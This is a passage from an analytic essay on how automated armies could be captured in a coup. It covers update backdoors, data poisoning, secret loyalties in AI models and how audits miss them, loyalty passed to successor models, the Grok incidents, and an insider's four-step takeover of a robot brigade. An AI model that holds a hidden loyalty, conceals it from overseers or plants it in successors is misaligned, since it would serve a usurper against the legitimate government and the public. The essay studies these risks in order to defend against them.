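An army is likely to run the same software on most of its robots, so one corrupted update could reach nearly all of them, including those whose operators have kept their passwords secure. The SolarWinds and M.E.Doc backdoors needed an internet connection to receive commands, and military robots may not have one. A backdoor in a robot could instead be triggered by a date, a location or a radio signal.

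Waiting is risky for the plotters. Suppose the defenders have a 10% chance each month of finding the backdoor. It then has a 39% chance of lasting nine months, about as long as the one in Orion, and an 8% chance of lasting two years. Plotters who can choose the day of the coup can keep the wait short. Those who need a particular opportunity, such as the death of a ruler, have to keep the backdoor in place through every update until then, and a routine release could remove it, as the clean M.E.Doc update did.

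Using a backdoor sparingly helps to hide it. An inspector who watched 50 of the 18,000 Orion customers, chosen at random, would have had about a 24% chance of picking even one that the attackers had hacked. But all 18,000 had the same corrupted file, and a team that took apart any one copy could have found the backdoor. Armies would therefore do better to examine a few robots' software thoroughly than to watch many robots for strange behaviour.

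One victim in 180 can be enough for a spy, but a usurper may need hundreds of robots to start following the usurper's orders at the same time. This would immediately reveal the backdoor, though secrecy would matter less by then. The usurper could also corrupt only the robots stationed in the capital.

Apart from secrecy, the defenders' worst problem is time. American agencies were still removing the SolarWinds intruders after six months, and a government facing a coup may have only hours. Its commanders could order the robots to reinstall an older version, but corrupted software might ignore the order or falsely report that it had complied. They would also need to know which older version was clean. After finding one backdoor in M.E.Doc's 1.5 gigabytes of software, ESET could not rule out others. It would be safer to load a trusted copy by cable through a part of the robot that updates cannot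 change, but someone would have to physically reach every machine.

### Reproducible builds, staged release and independent signing

Two people who compile the same source code usually get slightly different files, because compilers insert details such as the time and the names of folders. In a reproducible build, developers remove these differences so that the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. The army can compile its own copy and compare it with the manufacturer's. Comparing Orion with a second build, made from clean source code on a machine the attackers had not reached, would have exposed the backdoor before anyone installed it. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with different logins and compares the results.

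Reproducible builds do not help if the source code is malicious. Anyone who compiled XZ from Jia Tan's release package would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the package with the public source code would have revealed the extra script, but release packages often contain generated files that the public source code lacks, so a difference did not look suspicious. Reproducible builds also fail to detect Thompson's compiler backdoor if every builder uses the same compromised compiler, because their builds will match.

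Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if it turns out to be bad. An army with 1,000 robots might update ten in the first week, 100 by the end of the second and the rest in the third. An update that wrecked machines immediately would then wreck only ten. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages.

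That was an accident, but a deliberate attacker can delay the attack until the trial ends. The Orion backdoor stayed inactive for two weeks, so it would not have activated during the first week of this schedule. A backdoor set to activate on a certain date would pass any trial that ended before then. Releasing updates in stages also delays urgent repairs. If the enemy has found a way to jam the robots, the 900 still waiting for the fix stay vulnerable, and commanders will press for an exception. An attacker who can make an update look urgent may get the same exception.

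Robots can also require two signatures on an update, one from the manufacturer and one from a military office that has compiled and tested the software itself. An attacker inside the manufacturer then has to deceive or capture the military office as well. The office's signature adds no protection if its staff only check that the manufacturer's signature is valid. They also need to examine the file on equipment that the attacker does not control. In 2025 thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with the software through which several authorised people approved a transfer. Manufacturers may resist requiring a second signature because the office needs their source code to compile the software, and many of them treat that code as a trade secret.

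These defences are hardest to apply to the AI models inside the robots. Training spreads calculations over thousands of chips, and small differences in timing and rounding usually make a repeat run produce a different model. Repeating the run could also cost as much as the original. The army can confirm that it received the file the developer signed, but it has no copy from a second training run to compare it with, and it cannot work out whom the model would obey by reading the billions of numbers in the file.

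## Loyalty built in during training

A robot could obey a usurper without any break-in or altered code if its AI model learned to do so in training. How models learn whom to obey affects how easily someone could arrange this and whether an army could detect it.

### How training decides whom a model obeys

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, and predicts each next word. If it gives the word that actually follows a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* = 1 and grows as *p* falls. The training program then adjusts each of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the error slightly smaller:

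new weight = old weight − *η* × (slope of the error with respect to that weight),

where *η* is a small step size. Repeating this over billions of words gives the model grammar, facts and, from histories and novels, a good deal of knowledge about presidents, officers and coups. A pretrained model can continue a story about a loyal sergeant or a treacherous one, but it has no commander of its own.

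The model acquires a loyalty in fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Developers supply model answers, or reward the answers that human or automated graders prefer. If the robot in the examples always obeys its brigade commander and refuses everyone else, training adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to do the same. After training, whoever runs the system adds standing instructions, which come before every task and might name the officer on duty. Anyone with access can read these instructions and change them in a minute, with or without permission.

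Both fine-tuning and standing instructions can openly change whom a model serves. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 leading models that acted for one person while other people pressed them to act against that person's interests. Instructions about loyalty cut a Claude Sonnet model's rate of harmful responses to 19.4%, and fine-tuning made two small models behave similarly. But with both methods, models that protected their user better also refused more harmless requests. *Loyal Agents* (2026) finds that training a model to be more capable does not by itself make it loyal, since a loyal model also has to judge whose interests it represents and who may know what. A version of Feaver's always/never dilemma would apply to armed robots, because a robot trained to ignore doubtful orders will ignore some genuine ones.

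An inspector can find the line of code that makes ordinary software rank the president's orders above everyone else's, but in a trained model that rule exists only as the combined effect of billions of weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas poisoned training examples leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

### Open and secret loyalties

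A singular loyalty can be written openly into a contract. A defence ministry might require its supplier to train robots to put the president's orders above a court's. Lawmakers and journalists could find out and object. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, and that technical research should concentrate on secret ones, which are designed to escape such scrutiny.

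Kwon and colleagues use "principal" to mean the person, company or state that a secretly loyal model serves. They classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty is active, from only those where a single password appears to every situation. Action breadth is how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do, from one fixed act to anything it judges useful to the principal.

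A robot that halts when it receives a certain code has a loyalty that is narrow in both activation and behavior. If the code instead makes the robot plan whatever would best help the usurper, only the activation is narrow. A targeting model that rates one faction's vehicles as harmless has a loyalty that is always active but takes a single form. A model whose loyalty is broad in both respects looks for opportunities to act on it in every task and chooses its own methods.

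Testers can easily miss a narrow loyalty because they would have to find its trigger, but its maker has to foresee the situations where it will be useful. A broad loyalty can adapt to events, but it requires a more capable model, and there are more occasions when it could be exposed. A coup may not need a broad loyalty, because human plotters can do the planning if the robots accept orders from anyone who gives the right phrase.

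Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a principal. They wrote before GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, so their judgment about intelligence is now less reassuring. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by Kwon and colleagues, reports that researchers have already given small models narrow secret loyalties that some outside tests missed.

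### What 250 documents can do

Data poisoning means putting harmful text into a model's training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

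*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

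The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. An army may be more exposed to poisoning through fine-tuning data than through text from the public web, since developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

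Spot checks are unlikely to find so little text. If the 260 billion tokens came from 250 million documents, an inspector who read 100,000 of them at random would have less than a 10% chance of seeing any of the 250.

To serve a usurper, a model has to do much more than produce gibberish. It has to recognise its principal and act usefully in situations that its training did not cover, and the study gives no estimate of how many documents that would take. The study also did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows pretraining. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The leading models also have far more than 13 billion weights, although a robot with little onboard computing power might well use a model of about that size.

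Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. The researcher did this alone, though removing restrictions for all users is easier than making a model loyal to a particular person.

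### The chatbot that looked up Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a new chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a political question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer required. Grok searched Musk's posts and answered "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

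Willison found nothing about Musk in Grok's standing instructions and guessed that the model was drawing on information that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying that when users asked what Grok thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match them. The company added a standing instruction telling Grok not to rely on their stated beliefs. *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that xAI also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

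Grok's behaviour shows that a widely used model can give one person's views special weight even though its written instructions never mention that person. This was not a secret loyalty in the strict sense, because there is no evidence that anyone intended it. Users caught the behaviour quickly because Grok displayed its searches, but it would have been harder to spot if the model had relied on what it learned in training about Musk's opinions. A military model trained on public text would likewise learn who the president is and who owns the manufacturer, and might give their known wishes weight that nobody intended.

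### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that developers had hidden in a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to seek high scores from automated graders, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* attributes the auditors' success to finding the data that had implanted the objective. A defence ministry that can only query its supplier's model has the same limited access as the team that failed.

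Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a state, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which runs many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that examine a model's internal workings generally helped less.

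The success rate in AuditBench also depended on how the developers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped little on models that had learned from demonstrations and then had the stricter training against confessing. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, so more capable investigators may do better. But every model in the test had a planted behaviour, and an army would not know whether its own models had one.

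Suppose that one model in 100 has a secret loyalty, and that an audit catches 58% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the clean models. (The 58% comes from AuditBench and the other two numbers are invented.) Only about one flagged model in ten would have a secret loyalty. A model that passed would still have a 0.4% chance of having one, compared with 1% before the audit. The audit is worth doing, but passing it isn't enough to show that a model can be trusted to guard a parliament.

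Anthropic's own pre-release checks did better on an easier problem, detecting saboteur models that had not been trained to hide what they did. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones.

### Loyalty that passes to the next model

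AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Treutlein and colleagues, for example, mention that existing Claude models help develop later ones. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how this could spread a secret loyalty. Once AI does nearly all AI research, a disloyal model could tamper with its successor's development so that the successor shares its loyalty. The successor would do the same to the next model, until every advanced system from that company served the same principal.

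This resembles Thompson's compiler, which put its backdoor into every later compiler, but training doesn't copy exactly as a compiler does. If a loyalty had a 90% chance of surviving each new generation, it would have only a 59% chance of lasting through five. Forethought expects such attacks to become catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research. In January 2026 it thought outside testing could probably still catch a secret loyalty, but the results with narrow loyalties give less reason for optimism.

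Models can also pass on traits without any tampering. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes came to prefer the same animal, an effect called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports the same effect with ordinary prose. A teacher paraphrased unrelated sentences, and training on the paraphrases made students up to 19 percentage points more likely to favour the teacher's favourite animal. This happened even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal, so an inspector reading the text would not see the preference being passed on.

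The effect is fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the standing instructions. In one test, a student trained to prefer wolves named them in about 50% of its answers if the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% if there were none. Nief and colleagues studied two small models whose weights are public. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in commercial OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning method OpenAI does not publish.

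Being loyal to a general is also much more demanding for a model than preferring wolves. None of the teacher models in these experiments was trying to influence its students, as Forethought fears a future model would.

### Three conditions for catastrophe

Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, has since argued that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once.

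1. The principal can train the intended loyalty into the model.
2. The model can hide it from the developer and other legitimate overseers.
3. The model is capable enough, and has enough access to people or equipment, to advance the principal's aims.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code could make it hostile in unrelated conversations. A general who tried to plant a narrow loyalty might likewise get a model that openly praised dictators. Banerjee nevertheless thinks that developers can already meet the first condition or soon will. Concealment looks less certain, because a company can monitor a model's written reasoning and deny it private channels in a way that counterintelligence officers cannot with a human agent.

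For the third condition, Banerjee names three abilities, any one of which might be enough: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. Banerjee expects automated research to come first and control of robots to take longer. An automated army could change that order, since the government itself would put the model in charge of weapons. A coup would also require less of the model than Banerjee's worst cases, because the loyalty would have to stay hidden only until the day of the coup and would not have to pass to any successor.

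### Is a planted loyalty easier to stop than an accidental one?

Banerjee believes that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which training gives a model aims that nobody intended. The argument has five parts, some of which hold up better than others when the model runs an army.

If attackers have a method for planting loyalties, defenders could use it on their own copy of a model to learn what traces it leaves, though Banerjee presents this only as a possibility. In AuditBench, how easily the investigator found a behaviour depended heavily on how it had been planted. This gives the idea some support, but it also means that defenders who practise on the wrong method may learn little. An attacker who knows which audits a company uses can also keep adjusting the model until it passes them, as *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer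 motivations?* points out, whereas accidental misalignment does not adapt in this way.

Banerjee also expects attackers to plant the loyalty using a company's own AI research systems, which would let defenders catch them by reading what people ask those systems to do. These requests should be easier to understand than the work of a very advanced AI. But someone who poisons public web pages never sends the company's AI a message, and a foreign intelligence service can prepare its data on its own computers. A senior executive may be able to keep their requests out of the logs. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, audit finished models, and prevent anyone from replacing a model already in use. It suspects that the leading companies reliably do only the audits.

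The most important argument for armies is that someone who has built a secret loyalty into one company's model has probably not corrupted its rivals' models, so those can be used to check the corrupted model's work. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, could affect every company at once because they use similar methods. Kwon and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several suppliers.

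Suppose that each of two companies' models has a 10% chance of being loyal to the same usurper. If the risks are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are loyal to the usurper. If half of each model's risk instead comes from a common source that would corrupt both, that chance rises to about 5%.

Common sources are easy to find. Companies train on much of the same public web, where a few hundred documents may be enough to plant a simple backdoor, although each company filters its data differently. Two military suppliers might start from the same freely available model. Companies also train on text from other companies' models. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning is most consistent between models with the same origin, but it can cross between unrelated models if the training prompts cover a wide range of subjects.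 Nief and colleagues' results suggest that this route is weak for now. A head of state could more simply demand the same open loyalty from every supplier.

A second model also has to be consulted at the right time. Two models in a headquarters can compare every plan, but they will agree until the day of the coup if that is when the plotters first send the trigger phrase. An army could put both models in each robot and let it fire only if both approve. One disloyal model could not start an attack, but it could stop the robots from defending the government. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead of the others, in which case no rival model would be good enough to check that company's model.

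Every planted loyalty is also someone's deliberate act. If investigators trace it to an employee, the company can dismiss that person and retrain the model with more confidence, and the prospect of prison may deter others. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, can recur in the next training run. Banerjee accepts that foreign spies are harder to punish or keep out. A head of state or company chief may also control the investigators. A model's loyalty to a principal doesn't prove that the principal planted it, because a rival could have done so to disgrace them. A real culprit could also point to Grok and claim the loyalty was an accident.

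Finally, auditors can test for loyalty to particular people, whereas accidental aims could be almost anything. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes all technical staff with access to training. A longer list brings more false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 1% of names would produce about 20 false suspects from a list of 2,000, but usually none from a list of 25.

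Loyalty to the head of state, the most obvious suspect in a self-coup, is harder to test for because an army's machines are supposed to obey that person. Auditors have to find out whether the machines would still carry out an order after a court had ruled it illegal. A model that obeys whoever gives a secret phrase would pass every test based on names, because it isn't loyal to any of the people named. Plotters might also prefer this kind of loyalty because they could give the phrase to a successor if their leader died.

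## Administrators and palace insiders

The people best placed to copy a key, corrupt an update or build a secret loyalty into the machines already work with those machines or beside the ruler. In a human army, thousands of people can each do a little to stop a coup. As machines replace soldiers, more of that power passes to palace insiders, people whose closeness to the ruler or the means of command gives them power beyond their rank. For much of history, the most dangerous insiders were the ruler's bodyguards.

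### The auction of the Roman Empire

The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperor and was the main armed force in the capital. In AD 193 its soldiers killed the emperor and sold his position to another man. The senator Cassius Dio was in Rome at the time and described the events in *Roman History* (translated 1927).

Pertinax had won the guards over by promising them 12,000 sesterces each. He paid them but stopped them from plundering, and after 87 days about 200 of them marched into the palace with drawn swords. Dio thought Pertinax could probably have had them killed, because the night guard and the cavalry were at hand. But no other soldier blocked their way, and the palace staff, who also hated Pertinax, had opened every door. He went out to reason with the guards. Most of them sheathed their swords, but then one man attacked him and the others joined in.

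Two men then bid for the throne at the guards' camp. Sulpicianus, the city prefect and Pertinax's father-in-law, bid from inside, while Didius Julianus, a rich senator, bid from outside the gates. Soldiers carried the bids between them. When the price reached 20,000 sesterces per soldier, Julianus raised it to 25,000 and warned that Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax. The guards let Julianus in and declared him emperor. That evening the Senate confirmed him with armed soldiers in the chamber.

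The guards controlled Rome but not the armies on the frontiers. Three provincial governors, each with three legions, made their own bids for power, and one of them, Septimius Severus, marched on the city. The Senate deposed Julianus on 1 June. He died the next day after a reign of 66 days, and Severus entered Rome on 9 June, according to Livius' *Didius Julianus (2)*. Severus dismissed the guards and replaced them with men from his own legions. Herodian, another historian of the period, blamed later revolts by the guard on the failure to punish the murderers or prevent the auction.

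Severus could march on Rome because his legions obeyed him regardless of who held the palace. If a single root authority had controlled every legion, and the guards had seized it along with the palace, he would have had no army.

### Presidential guards and elite units in West Africa

On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard of Niger detained President Mohamed Bazoum, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, took his place. The army's leaders endorsed the coup a day later, saying they wanted to avoid bloodshed.

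Three years later, the guard kept Tiani in power. On 29 August 2026 mutinous soldiers attacked several sites in the capital, Niamey, and took state television off the air for just over an hour. Citing security and diplomatic sources, Ehigiator (2026), in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, reports that the guard drove them back from the palace and retook the air base with Russian help. AfricaLog's *Niger : Une unité des forces spéciales au cœur du coup d’État manqué* (2026) identifies the attackers as a special reconnaissance brigade that the junta had created to fight terrorism after its own coup. That report is brief and cites only the authorities. If it is right, both plots came from units that the ruler at the time had relied on.

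*African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) finds the same pattern across the region. Governments fighting jihadists, often with American support, gave their best equipment and training to a few elite units while the rest of the army and the defence ministry stagnated. These units did most of the fighting, took the heaviest losses and came to see themselves as the guardians of the state. Special forces seized power in Guinea in 2021, and officers from counterterrorism units did so twice in Burkina Faso in 2022. Special forces also attempted a coup in Benin in December 2025, but it failed within hours after Nigeria launched air strikes and the regional bloc ECOWAS helped the government.

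All of these cases come from countries that had a coup or a coup attempt. They can't show how much elite units raise the risk without a comparison with countries that have such units and no coups. They do suggest that a government should be careful about giving its only automated brigade to one favoured unit.

### Coup-proofing with rival forces

Coup-proofing refers to measures that make a ruler harder to overthrow. One common form is counterbalancing, in which the ruler keeps rival forces outside the army's command. Erica De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news reports to compile data on these forces in 110 countries over fifty years (*6+1 Questions*, De Bruin 2021).

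Counterbalancing makes coups more likely to fail, but it does not reduce the number of attempts. De Bruin found that the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. Resentment in the army may explain this, but rulers may also create new forces when they already suspect a plot, and the data cannot rule this out, according to The Strategy Bridge. De Bruin found the rise after rulers created militias and intelligence services, but found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police.

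This protection may create other dangers. In *Trading coups for civil war*, Powell (2014) finds that African states with more of these rival forces have a significantly higher risk of civil conflict. Powell theorizes that leaders who fear a coup weaken their own armies to prevent one, accepting a greater risk of rebellion. De Bruin told Hamilton College that counterbalancing can also encourage rulers to repress civilians.

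A government could apply the same idea to machines by keeping two fleets of robots with separate commanders and keys. But human guards resist a coup largely because the new rulers might disband their unit, and robots have no jobs to protect. The second fleet will resist only if the people who hold its credentials decide to use it. There may be five of these people instead of five thousand, few enough for plotters to bribe or arrest in one night. If both fleets also depend on the same contractor to run their computers, a single person may be able to disable one fleet and command the other.

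The year a government introduces an automated guard could also be dangerous, because officers who expect robots to replace their units have a reason to act while they still command soldiers. De Bruin's results for presidential guards are somewhat reassuring, but none of those guards threatened to make most of the army unnecessary.

### What an administrator can do

A privileged administrator is a technician who can change a system in ways that ordinary users and their superiors cannot. Suppose a brigade's control software keeps a table of accounts, with each person's name and permissions. The general's account can order any robot to fire, while a mechanic's can only open the maintenance menu. The general can't edit the table, but the administrator can, because somebody has to add new officers and remove those who leave. The administrator may be a corporal or a contractor.

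Such a person could take command of the brigade in four steps.

1. Create an account in the name of an invented colonel.
2. Give it the general's permissions. If the robots require digital signatures, the server that issues credentials will sign one for the colonel as it would for any new officer.
3. Remove everyone else's permissions, so that nobody can send a contrary order.
4. Delete the entries in the log, the software's record of who did what.

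The robots would then receive validly signed orders from a properly registered officer. Nobody needs to steal a password, and the general may not learn of the problem until their own password stops working.

An army can immediately copy each log entry to a separate computer that another team runs. The administrator cannot erase that copy, so investigators can later work out what happened. The copy will prevent a coup only if somebody on the other team reads it in time and has the power to act.

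### San Francisco, July 2008

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco. He built FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that carried email, databases and internet access for most city departments, and from the spring of 2007 he was the only person who could administer it. The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *People v. Childs* (2013) gives the fullest account of what he did with that position.

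His manager, Herbert Tong, knew the danger but needed the network finished and didn't want to upset the one engineer who could finish it. When Childs went on leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong handed it back unopened to prove that nobody had used them. In February 2008 Tong asked for the passwords and Childs refused.

Childs had also made it hard for anyone to get in without him. Network devices normally store their settings in memory that survives a power cut, but he kept the central devices' settings only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A technician who restarted a device to reset its password would therefore have erased its settings. The day before the city confronted him, he disabled the ports that let technicians plug in directly. The next morning he set the central devices to accept administrator logins from only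 one computer. When layoffs threatened, he told a colleague that he had "the keys to the kingdom", which he later called a joke about his skill.

On 9 July Childs's superiors told him he was being moved to other work and asked for the passwords. He denied having access, then gave them false passwords. A police inspector who joined the meeting also failed to get the real ones. Officers arrested Childs three days later, and a court set bail at $5 million. On 21 July he gave the real passwords to Mayor Gavin Newsom in what CRN's *San Francisco Prosecutor Exposes City Passwords* calls a secretly arranged jailhouse meeting.

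The network ran without an outage for those twelve days, and more than 65 departments kept using it. But the city could not repair it, change its settings or add new departments, and outside experts failed to get in. Staff had to postpone maintenance on the building's power supply, because switching it off might have erased the settings.

The city caused the first failure after the arrest. Prosecutors opposing a bail reduction filed in open court a list of 137 group usernames and passwords for remote access. The city changed them nearly two days later, which locked everyone out of the remote service until they updated their computers, according to CIO's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case*.

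At trial, Childs said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security and not competent to run it. He had a point about the meeting on 9 July, which other staff were listening to over a speakerphone. Three experts testified that giving out a password that way was unwise. But he hadn't raised security when he refused, and he had sent details of the network's design to the Library of Congress in an attempt to copyright them.

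The jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison and later ordered him to pay the city almost $1.5 million. Childs argued on appeal that the law was meant for outside hackers, not for employees with permission to use the system. The court disagreed because several other offences in the statute require unauthorised access and this one doesn't. It concluded that the offence also covers people who abuse access they hold lawfully, but added that not every misuse of an employer's computer is a crime.

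Locking San Francisco out of its network did not let Childs govern the city, but in a coup, locking others out might be enough. Robots locked in the same way would carry on with their last orders or stay parked, and plotters with a few hundred human soldiers would need far less time to seize power than the twelve days Childs's lockout lasted.

### Snowden and the Grok change

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the NSA in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of secret files about the agency's surveillance. Few people of his rank needed to read them. NSA officials later said moving documents between servers had been part of his job, so copying them did not look strange. There is no sign that he could also direct the agency's operations, and he had to flee abroad before the articles appeared.

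The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded with plans to cut the number of system administrators by about 90% and to require two people for some sensitive tasks. Suppose each administrator has a 0.1% chance of turning against the agency in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 63% with 1,000 administrators, about 10% with 100, and 0.1% with one. But an agency with a single administrator would have the problem San Francisco had with Childs. Requiring two people for each change avoids this trade-off, as long as the two do not conspire.

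An insider can also change how a system behaves for all of its users. On 14 May 2025, somebody altered the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok then responded to questions about baseball or a streaming service with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI removed the change within a day. Nearly two days after the change was made, the company said that it was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

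xAI did not name the person responsible, and outsiders have only its account of what happened. Newsday attributes the change to an employee, but Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* points out that xAI did not say so in its description of the incident. Gizmodo suspected someone more senior but admitted it had no proof.

It was the second such incident that year. In February, Grok had been told to disregard sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent staff from changing them without review and monitor its answers around the clock. In July, after Grok had posted antisemitic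 comments, US senators were still asking which of these checks the company had put in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

Users noticed the May change within hours because it was clumsy. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok that day, thought whoever made the change had mistakenly caused the answer to appear far more often than intended. Users would see no sign of a change to a robot's instructions that applied only to orders from one person, or only on one date.

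### Technicians, executives and heads of state

Technicians have the most direct access to the machines and a good excuse for using it, since maintenance often happens at night and few of their superiors understand the work. But they are badly placed to rule after a coup. An unknown engineer who announced on television that they now commanded the army would have to persuade ministers, banks and foreign governments to deal with them, while anyone with physical access to the machines tried to switch them off.

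Senior executives of a company that supplies the army's AI may never touch a control console, but they can tell technicians to make a change and give a business reason for it. They may also have better AI tools than anyone outside the company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced AI systems to run first inside the companies that build them, where few people have privileged access and outsiders may not know what the systems can do. They warn that this could let a company accumulate power undetected, and they recommend rules on who may use such systems, with oversight by a board and a separate team. These recommendations are addressed to the companies, so an executive planning a coup might get to choose the overseers. After a coup, the executive would have money, staff and machines but no public office, and would probably need a politician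 as a partner.

Heads of state usually know the least about the machines but have the best chance of keeping control once they seize it. They can appoint the administrators and replace those who object, and an emergency gives them a respectable reason for almost any order. They already have a police force, a treasury and supporters who voted for them or owe them their jobs. Generals come close to this position in countries where people are used to military rule. In Guinea-Bissau, the officers who took power on 26 November 2025 still held it a year later and had postponed the promised elections indefinitely, according to *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch, les militaires verrouillent le pouvoir* (Ndong, 2026).

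### The self-coup

A leader who attempts a self-coup already holds genuine credentials, so there is no theft to detect and no stolen key to revoke.

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote to end it, 190 to 0, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. The commander of the army's special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving that order. Many of the soldiers at the building moved slowly and avoided using force.

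Robots that accepted Yoon's credential could have closed the building before the lawmakers arrived. Training them to obey the law as well might not have helped, because the Korean constitution lets the president declare martial law in certain emergencies. The robots would have had to decide within minutes whether this decree was valid. Four months later, the Constitutional Court ruled that it wasn't and removed Yoon from office.

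Coup-proofing offers little protection against self-coups. De Bruin's book covers traditional military coups, not self-coups, and the forces it describes are mostly ones that rulers set up to protect themselves. A presidential guard that would fight a rebellious general may well help the president close parliament. An automated guard may well do the same, and it would have fewer people in it to object.

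One partial remedy is a credential that expires when the leader's term does. A president who lost an election and refused to leave would then lose command of the robots when the term ended. This works only if someone else controls the root key, because otherwise the president can issue a new credential. An expiry date also does nothing to stop a president who acts mid-term, as Yoon did in the third year of a five-year term.

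### Arresting the usurper

The obvious reply to fears of a coup by technicians is that administrators have no public authority and the police can arrest them. This was correct in San Francisco, where Childs had no followers, the police didn't need his network to find him, and he gave up the passwords after nine days in jail.

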